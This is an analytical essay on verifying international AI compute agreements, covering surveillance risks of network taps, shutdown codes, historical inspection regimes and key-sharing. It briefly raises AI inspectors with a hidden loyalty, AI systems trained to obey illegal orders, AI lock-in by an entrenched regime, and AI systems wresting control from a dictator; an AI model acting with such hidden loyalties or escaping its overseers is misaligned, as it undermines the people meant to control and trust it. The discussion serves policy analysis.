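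Whether the monitoring hardware could be used for surveillance depends partly on its design. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware. For example, a tap whose fixed circuit can only compute fingerprints can't record a conversation. A programmable tap would be easier to repair, but whoever controlled its updates could make it record everything. Even a fingerprint reveals a little, because anyone who guesses the exact contents of a batch can confirm the guess by fingerprinting it and comparing the results. Mixing a secret random number into each batch prevents this.

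The risk of abuse also depends on what the agreement forbids. Inspectors can check some limits on training by rerunning calculations, without interpreting any text. But to check a ban on certain uses, a person or an AI has to read the prompts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents its design as able to do both. The parties could therefore move from checking training to checking what people ask by approving a new program, with no new equipment.

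Zero data retention would block much of this route, since nobody can read what the operator has deleted. But it conflicts with recomputation, which requires the prover to keep its records until the verifier has chosen a sample. As a compromise, the verifier could choose a sample every day and the prover could delete the rest. With 3,000 checks on 17 billion daily requests, inspectors would pick about one request in 5.7 million. Someone who sent 20 requests a day for 50 years would have about a 6% chance of ever having one picked. With the rest deleted, the parties could no longer search old records for new kinds of violation. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm the deletion, because even if a memory wipe confirms that a server is empty, someone may have copied the data first.

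### How SWIFT became a weapon

Control over a communications network has already given the US government two of these powers, to read messages and to cut off users. Banks that send money abroad rely on SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted those messages to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, so the Treasury could demand them with administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval.

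SWIFT complied and obtained some limits in return. Analysts had to show a link to terrorism before each search, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's representatives could stop a search. The public did not know about the programme until the New York Times and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006. By then SWIFT was carrying about 11 million messages a day for nearly 8,000 institutions.

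Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law. SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it no longer kept US copies of messages between European banks. The Treasury then needed European consent, which it got in a 2010 agreement. The agreement required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the written requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them anyway.

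SWIFT became a means of coercion in 2012. Members of the US Congress had threatened it with sanctions if it kept serving Iran, and the EU then ordered it to disconnect the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. About 30 banks lost access, and most got it back in 2016 under the nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again in November 2018, although the EU opposed the American sanctions.

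Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, built a general theory on this case in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. Some rich and powerful states have lacked these, so they couldn't use either effect.

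An AI monitoring system would deliberately create hubs. If it kept all its unencrypted data in one country, that country's courts and police could demand it, as the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's data in Virginia. If one office issued the licences that keep chips running, whoever controlled that office could shut the chips down by withholding licences. The Treasury's searches had real limits, which seem to have lasted, but those limits covered only reading the data. They did not stop governments from using SWIFT to cut off Iran.

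### Threatening to cut off compute

Someone can threaten to cut off compute only if they hold a licence-signing key, have authority over the people who hold one, or control the buildings. A device that only reports violations doesn't give anyone this power. A register helps only indirectly, by telling officials which building to visit. Inside its own borders, a government can already order a company to stop work.

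Shutdown codes would extend that reach abroad, though mutually assured compute destruction limits the threat because the attacker would lose its own chips too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers this a big improvement on earlier proposals. In comments that thezvi quotes, he contrasts a system in which any of two to five actors could stop AI computing everywhere with one in which they could cut off chosen enemies and exempt themselves.

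That protection works between states of similar strength, but it does little for a single company or a small country. Suppose a newspaper rents 200 of a country's two million AI chips. Cutting it off would idle only 0.01% of the country's computing power, so the government could threaten to do it with almost no harm to itself. It might never have to carry out the threat, because the editors would know what had happened to others. Licences for individual chips make this selective pressure easy. A mechanism that could only stop all of a country's chips at once would prevent it, but would also be useless against a small violation.

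### The inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed inspectors and analysts from governments, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. With this help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

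Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment. The security services that hid them also protected Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who worked out how Iraq moved its files also learned how the president's guards operated. By 1996 inspectors were carrying scanners to record the guards' radio traffic during inspections, and foreign intelligence agencies helped interpret the recordings. This was arguably legitimate, since the aim was to find weapons, but the recordings would also have been useful to anyone planning to kill or overthrow Saddam.

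UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories with cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that some of the technicians who installed and maintained this system were American intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, and had put some stations near important military links. According to Gellman, American agencies had used the inspection teams as cover for about three years without telling UNSCOM. American officials said their help had served the inspectors' work and denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government.

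On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The next day, just after the inspectors had left, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Their targets included the security services that the inspectors had studied. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and it let no more inspectors in until November 2002, when a successor commission arrived. The new commission's staff worked for the UN instead of for their home governments. Western governments had gone almost four years without their best source of information. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons stockpiles that no longer existed.

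The states that lend staff and equipment gain most from capturing an inspectorate in this way, and to do it they need the right to install and repair devices on the other side's territory. Iraq could not open the relay stations and check what was inside. Cankaya's design is much better in this respect because the prover can check everything the tap sends, but the equipment is still unproven. Friedman writes that a state would still have to trust, among other things, that the other side won't use inspections to spy. Friedman also notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, much of the work on physical inspection and side-channel protection (blocking accidental or hidden signals) has not begun or is behind schedule.

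A state could also capture the inspectors to control their verdicts. It might have them clear its own secret project, or accuse a rival as a pretext for withholding codes. Separately built computers in the sealed room make this harder when recomputation can settle the question. They would not help much if every side had accepted an AI inspector with a hidden loyalty.

### Turning the system on citizens

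Inspectors looking for secret training runs would report full compliance even if a government were spying on its own people, and its treaty partners may not care about the spying. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection to Plan A in a critique quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He argued that the verification system would detect states that defect from the plan but would not prevent abuse by states that follow it.

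To take this route, a government needs plaintext within its borders and officials willing to use it. Needing so many officials used to be a serious obstacle. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, roughly one for every 180 people, and about twice as many informants. AI would reduce the number of people needed. At one minute per request, reading 17 billion requests a day would take 35 million people working eight-hour days. A screening model that needed 1% as much computing as the chatbot could read the same requests using 2,000 of the 200,000 chips that answered them.

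Officials can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had assembled police and troops, but nobody gave the order to shoot, and the East German regime collapsed within months. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would need the consent of far fewer people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that once AI systems run much of the economy, the government and the military, a few people who chose the systems' goals could make all the important decisions. AI systems might refuse an illegal order if trained to, but whoever controls the training can also train them to obey.

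Kokotajlo hopes the same technology could reduce surveillance. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that citizens could keep their own data while the government sent in an AI auditor to answer one question, such as whether someone is a terrorist. The auditor would report only that answer and then delete itself. This could be an improvement on agencies that collect everything and search it later.

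The system would also make it very easy to ask a question about everyone. One yes-or-no answer for each of 330 million people comes to about 41 megabytes, less than many phone videos. If the question were "does this person support the opposition?", the answers would be a complete list of the government's opponents. A limit on how much information leaves the auditor can't protect people from a single harmful question, so their safety depends on who approves the questions.

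### Could such a regime last?

Most abuses of power end eventually, but several theorists have asked whether some future regime might never lose power, and how surveillance and AI would contribute to that. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition covers good and bad arrangements, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and a singleton needn't be a state. A US-China consortium that no one could challenge might therefore qualify while both countries kept their own governments.

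Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races and other contests that no country can quit on its own. But if it turned out badly, there would be no rival to replace it.

Bostrom returned to surveillance in 2019 with the vulnerable world hypothesis. He imagined an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city. If some people would certainly do it and no one could withdraw the invention, a government would have to catch every attempt in advance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious scenes to human officers. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He did not recommend building it, and he recognised that it could help a despot. Even without abuse, people who know that someone may be watching tend to avoid unpopular opinions and habits.

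Narrow verification looks much better than the freedom tag because it monitors industrial equipment rather than people. It can do this only as long as dangerous AI needs that equipment.

The economist Bryan Caplan observed in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian regimes had seldom fallen to popular revolt. Some lost wars, and others softened when less committed successors replaced a founding dictator, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Freer countries also put pressure on these regimes because they were visibly richer and gave defectors somewhere to go. A world government would remove that outside pressure, and technologies that prolonged a ruler's life or exposed disloyal subordinates would make succession less dangerous to the regime. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, and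 he thought the chance would be much higher if every country came under one government.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how AI could remove the problem of succession. Human institutions change over time because their members die and successors interpret the founders' rules differently. An AI system that can do everything people can could be stored as exact copies in many places, with error correction to repair damaged files. If later officials disagreed about what a rule meant, they could restart an early copy and ask it. With enough economic and military power to prevent a revolt, an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

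These arguments give only limited evidence that a regime would last so long. Caplan had only a handful of totalitarian regimes to learn from, and his 5% is a personal guess. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and their mechanism needs AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their builders intended. A dictator whose AI systems did not do this might lose control to them. For a monitoring agreement, Caplan's point about outside pressure may be the most useful. Two governments that inspect each other are still rivals and have some reason to expose each other's abuses, but they may lose that reason if they come to value the agreement more.

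### The dispute over Plan A

When the AI Futures Project released Plan A, much of the argument was about whether the plan or the race it would replace was the greater threat to freedom. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected to governments' physical access to nearly all AI use and compared the network taps to letting the state open every file on a person's computer.

According to the critique, the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100s worldwide could serve consumers with zero data retention under the privacy rule. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, "probabilistic" version, which presumably keeps some of the data at random, and 100 billion could run with no such rule. If the world filled all three allowances, the strict rule would cover one chip in a million. The world's entire stock at the end of 2025, about 22 million, would fit within the second allowance, so the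 figures are less alarming for the near future than for the 2030s. But only comparatively weak models would qualify for strict privacy, according to the critique.

This objection depends on governments being able to read what passes through the taps. If the taps produced only fingerprints, as in Cankaya's design, they would add much less to a government's existing powers. The objection also assumes that people have more privacy now, which several readers doubted. One pointed out that the US government can in theory already monitor conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. Another answered that the government must currently go through that company and give a reason, even a false one, whereas Plan A would give it direct access to the hardware. That difference seems important, because a company can challenge an order in court or make it public.

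Plan A's response to Krier went further, arguing that the taps would spread power. It said that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or ruin it with export controls. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see. This argument makes sense for the code that trains AI models, where secrecy could hide a model's loyalty to a president or chief executive, but not for customers' conversations, which Plan A says should stay private. It therefore holds only if the equipment can reliably separate research from customer traffic. One Plan A author also conceded in the discussion that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which would be a downside if they behaved badly.

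The comparison with drug regulation that Alexander makes in Astral Codex Ten works best for the register of chips. Inspectors at a Xanax factory don't learn what its customers are thinking, and neither would inspectors who count H100s. The comparison is weaker for taps, which handle the customers' words. Even drug regulation has created records that police want. The US Drug Enforcement Administration has used administrative subpoenas to obtain patients' prescription records from Oregon's database, and it successfully fought the state's demand that it get a court order first.

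Alexander also argued that AI companies already watch their users. A mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Alexander concluded that Plan A's zero data retention might be the only way to end such monitoring. His conclusion depends on governments keeping the privacy rule. He also conceded that a less idealistic government could concentrate power by banning open-weight models and dropping the requirement to publish algorithms.

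The technology writer Ramez Naam thought that Plan A's proposals were profoundly authoritarian despite its anti-authoritarian intentions, and that they violated at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. The plan's defenders replied that the AI race is worse. The AI Futures Project expects that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, a tiny group or one person would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Anyone who accepts that forecast has reason to tolerate a good deal of government monitoring to prevent that outcome.

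The forecast assumes that superintelligence is possible soon and that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Buterin said he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's camp if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, but he didn't know which to believe. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more willing to slow AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people had ignored many earlier red lines.

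Even if the forecast is right, governments might not carry out Plan A as written. The commenter who argued that every safe plan has a power-grabbing variant used zero data retention as the example. If Washington and Beijing could sign Plan A, they could also sign a version without this privacy rule, which would give each more power over its own citizens. The inspections would work just as well, so both sides would still get the protection they wanted from the deal. One reply was that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator.

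The commenter's argument assumes that each government acts as one person who wants more power, and that nobody outside the negotiations can stop it. Neither is true of the United States today, where Congress, courts and companies often obstruct the president, and voters can vote the president out. By the same reasoning, every tax office would become a tool of dictatorship, but many have not. The argument is more persuasive about China, where the government faces few such obstacles, and it would become more persuasive everywhere if AI replaced the officials and soldiers whose cooperation governments now need. Kokotajlo accepted in the interview that having several AI companies and publishing their research would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

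## Who should hold the keys and judge violations?

A government can misuse a monitoring system without touching the equipment if it alone decides what the evidence means. An agreement therefore has to settle in advance who interprets an alarm and who may change the rules that inspectors apply.

### From an alarm to a finding

Suppose an American verifier picks one commitment from a Chinese data centre. In the sealed room, all three computers rerun the request and get the same answer, but it differs from the recorded one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions some innocent explanations, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or software misjudging an unusual case. The prover may also have recorded the wrong settings, or the data centre may have run a model it never declared.

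False alarms like this would be routine, because Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of requests a day even with sparse sampling. If verifiers make five million checks a day across all monitored sites, and one check in a million wrongly fails, that makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. A real violation that set off ten alarms could easily go unnoticed among them.

The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, and Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning. But if they blamed every alarm on the equipment, a cheater could use the same excuse.

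The pattern of alarms gives inspectors some help in telling hardware faults from inaccurate job descriptions. If an agreement covered 20 million chips in 100,000 pods and faults struck at random, two alarms from the same pod in the same week would happen only about once in three years. But real faults cluster, because a failing chip makes repeated errors. Inspectors could therefore move the suspect job to different hardware. If the errors stopped, the chip was probably at fault, and if they continued, the prover's description of the job was probably wrong.

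Inspectors could also leave a few alarms unexplained if the agreement limits only training. At the request rates in Cankaya's example, a cheat who caused one extra alarm a day would be falsifying about 340,000 answers a day, roughly the work of four chips. Four chips are far too few to train a frontier model, though they might be enough to help someone design a weapon.

### Revealing a little more each time

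Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that reveals more evidence in stages until they can attribute an alarm to error or malice, but leaves its design open. It might look like this:

1. The computers in the sealed room repeat the check on spare hardware. A one-off fault disappears, and nobody learns anything new about the data.
2. The verifier samples more records from the same pod and the same hours, to see whether the problem is isolated.
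3. The prover discloses technical details of the job, such as the chip type and software version, but not its content.
4. An AI inspector reads the content inside the sealed room and answers questions from an agreed list.
5. A joint team visits the site and takes suspect parts away for testing.

If the first stage cleared 95% of the 1,800 false alarms, and the next two together cleared 90% of the rest, about nine a year would reach the AI inspector. These percentages are illustrative. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system first and learn what its typical false alarms look like.

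The prover gives up some secrecy at each stage, so a dishonest verifier might raise alarms just to see more. A quota would limit this. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If the prover refused to go on to the next stage, the agreement could treat that refusal as a violation, much as the 1946 consultants treated an unauthorised uranium mine. Inspectors would then not have to prove what the prover was hiding.

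Some alarms would still have no clear cause. Inspectors should be free to report them as unexplained, because if they had to choose between guilt and innocence, they would be guessing.

### Reporting facts or judging compliance

The test-ban organisation gives its members data and leaves accusations to them, while the IAEA's board votes on whether a state has broken its obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) moved from providing data towards judging violations. In Syria, its fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint panel with the UN named culprits until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

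In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify those responsible. Russia objected that this went beyond the treaty. In 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

A body that only reports facts gives a government less reason to capture it, but it also lets each side interpret the facts as it likes, as happened over Lop Nur. A body that judges can end such an argument if the losing side accepts its authority. For AI, the parties could define violations numerically in advance, which would leave inspectors less to judge. Inspectors might then report that a site had more than 10^24 unexplained operations, an amount both governments had already agreed to call a serious breach. Someone would still have to decide whether the operations were really unexplained.

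### Unanimity, majorities and weighted votes

If that decision requires unanimity, the accused state can veto it. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member opposes it, including the winner. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a government can avoid a final ruling by appealing.

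Majority voting removes the veto but allows one bloc to outvote the other. Weighted voting requires members to agree on what determines the weights. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes largely follow economic size, the most important decisions need 85% of the vote, so the United States can block them alone with its share of about 16%. If votes in an AI agreement followed computing power, China would have only about 9%, based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, and would surely refuse such a system.

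The default when members disagree also matters. Under the test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs 30 of 51 votes. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a surprise "challenge" inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That rule favours inspection much more strongly, yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. To request one, a government has to publicly accuse another government, and the accusation may be wrong. Random checks avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

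### Plan A's missing procedure

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see and destroy each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to prohibit. In Plan A's example of a dispute over a new training method, the American president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

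The critic objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, such as the WTO's dispute system. A government would want to know the procedure before it exposed its economy to mutually assured compute destruction. The critic also suspects that the procedure is missing because any version that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

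One of the AI Futures Project's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well, but might work on a procedure later. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. In a list of further research published the day after Plan A, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project asked for designs for an American regulator that would reason well and resist capture. He called domestic governance an area of particular uncertainty.

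The reply is reasonable for a first draft, since even an unstructured agreement might be better than a race. But the critic is right that the procedure affects whether states would sign. The two strongest states can stay out of a vague treaty that a small state might sometimes accept because it has little choice.

### Why would they stay?

Friedman doubts that a good procedure would be enough, because monitoring can reveal a breach without giving either state a reason to stay in the deal. The two governments would first have to settle who keeps the technological lead and who gets access to frontier research. Plan A offers China published algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those concessions are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

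Friedman also argues that Plan A relies on each country having the other's strengths. The United States would have to direct its industry the way China can, although Congress, courts and private owners could obstruct this. China would have to accept independent auditing and truthful disclosure, which its political system handles poorly. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own leverage over chip production and would want something in return for taking part.

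Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, along with third-party dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. This seems a better way to learn whether two rivals can handle an ambiguous alarm than starting with 20 million chips. But if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, a gradual agreement may still cover only a handful of test sites when governments need it to cover everything.

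A body that only reports violations leaves punishment to states. They might restore export controls, impose sanctions or resume their own training, or they might do nothing, as after North Korea's breach. The body can't prevent inaction without gaining the power to compel states to act.

### Sharing the keys

Some control over a monitoring system depends on cryptographic keys. A sealed-room computer runs a new program only if it carries valid digital signatures, and a chip accepts a new rule only under the same condition. Under a *k*-of-*n* arrangement, *n* parties each hold a key, and the device accepts a change only when at least *k* of them have signed it.

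One key can also be split into pieces, as the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979. For example, suppose the secret is the number 7, where the line *y* = 7 + 2*x* crosses the vertical axis. One person gets the point (1, 9), another (2, 11) and a third (3, 13). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any number. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three people. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. But whoever combines the pieces then has the whole key, so rivals would probably prefer separate signatures.

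Cankaya's design, in which both governments sign each program, is a 2-of-2 arrangement. The table compares it with two alternatives that add three other countries. Its figures assume that each key holder, independently of the others, has a 20% chance of refusing a sensible change and a 10% chance of being captured by an attacker.

| Who must sign | Sensible change passes | Attacker gets enough keys | Can the US and China act alone? | Can others overrule one of them? |
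|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the US and China (2-of-2) | 64% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Any three of the five (3-of-5) | 94% | 0.9% | No | Yes |
| The US, China and one of the other three | 63% | 0.3% | No | No |

The 3-of-5 arrangement is by far the least prone to deadlock and slightly harder to capture than 2-of-2, but countries don't decide independently. The United States and two close allies could approve a program that read Chinese data, so China would be unlikely to accept the arrangement unless it trusted at least some of the other key holders.

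The 2-of-2 arrangement protects each superpower from the other but doesn't protect their citizens, because Washington and Beijing could agree to drop a privacy rule that neither likes. Also requiring one outside signature would make that harder and add almost no deadlock, but it is difficult to find outsiders that neither superpower can pressure.

Deadlock does little harm when the old rule is good enough to keep, but it is more serious when engineers need to replace a broken signature algorithm quickly. The parties could set a lower threshold for approving urgent repairs if they also agreed on a strict definition of a repair. Without that definition, someone would eventually try to get a new surveillance program approved as a repair.

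### What each safeguard prevents

Publishing the designs of taps and filters makes it harder to hide an extra function in them, the way American technicians hid one in the relay stations in Iraq. Outsiders can look for flaws in the designs, and inspectors can check randomly chosen devices against them. But publication can't reveal sabotage inside a chip, and it doesn't stop a government from misusing the equipment openly.

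Mixed inspection teams protect against spying by one country. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the prover could insist on inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch each other. A spy would then have to fool or recruit colleagues from other countries. This works less well if those countries are allies, or if one of them pays for the whole inspectorate.

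Deletion rules prevent a later government from searching old records for its opponents. They also destroy evidence, so an agreement would have to let inspectors preserve any record under investigation. A verifier could abuse that exception by challenging records just to keep them, which is another reason to limit the number of challenges and give each one a deadline.

An expiry date makes a government justify a power again instead of keeping it by default, but it is a weak protection if renewal becomes routine. In 2008 the US Congress passed Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress gave it an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that have to help. For AI monitoring, the safest default may be for the equipment to stop working unless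 the parties renew it, but a state that wanted to race could then wait for the expiry date.

The right to leave protects a state against an inspectorate that its rivals have captured. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. With 300,000 H100s, a departing state could complete nine runs of 10^26 operations in that time, so a notice period helps only if inspections continue until it ends. The right to leave also offers little protection if a rival can disable a state's chips on the day that state leaves.

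### How a narrow mandate grows in law

Lawyers can widen an organisation's powers without amending its treaty. In September 1948 Jewish extremists in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation, but its Charter gave it no power to bring a claim against a state. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one anyway.

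In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the International Court of Justice advised that the UN has powers its Charter doesn't mention if they arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and decided by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim on behalf of its agents. Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented on the second point, thought implied powers should come only from powers the Charter expressly grants.

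The difference between these views would matter a great deal to an AI inspectorate. Suppose its treaty requires it to ensure that nobody trains a dangerous model. Its lawyers could argue that it can't do this without the power to inspect small clusters, question researchers and obtain electricity bills. If its duty is only to compare declared clusters with a register, it could claim very few implied powers. Drafters could therefore keep the mandate narrow by describing a task instead of a goal, and by stating that the body has only the powers listed.

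Courts sometimes refuse to extend a mandate. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the same court whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. In 1996 the judges declined to answer, because the legality of weapons lay outside the organisation's work on health. But most extensions never reach a court. If inspectors start doing something new and the member states accept it for years, that practice can influence how lawyers read the treaty.

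Technical limits are harder to reinterpret than legal ones. A tap that can only compute fingerprints can't record conversations, however lawyers interpret the treaty. To get around this limit, someone would have to install a different device, which would take time, and the other side might notice.

But a government can order that too. In 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove an iPhone's protection against repeated password guesses. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Because of the technical limit, the government had to ask openly, but Apple still needed a legal right to object.

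Technical limits are probably better than legal ones at preventing gradual expansion and stopping officials from acting alone. Legal limits matter more when a government is willing to replace the equipment. Technical limits are also in tension with flexibility, because Cankaya wants the system to adapt to new rules without new hardware, which would make bad rules as easy to adopt as good ones.

### What governments have offered

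No government has yet proposed an inspectorate of this kind. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

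A warning channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but each government would decide what to report about its own systems. A week after Bessent's speech, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or approved a machine's. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China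 Safety Coordination*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation", according to press pool reports cited in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) quotes him as promising to block "globalist regulation". The CBS wording is closer to a rejection of any international authority, though a mutual inspection deal between two governments might not count as "globalist".

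Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. The independent checks come closest to verification, but they concern whether companies manage their risks, and the announcement doesn't mention states inspecting each other. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the mid-December G20 meeting in Miami, where Trump and Xi also expect to meet.

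These talks could still help prepare for inspections. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to work on verification measures, while avoiding any regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse. It also wants the American government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could measure how often compliant equipment triggers a false alarm.
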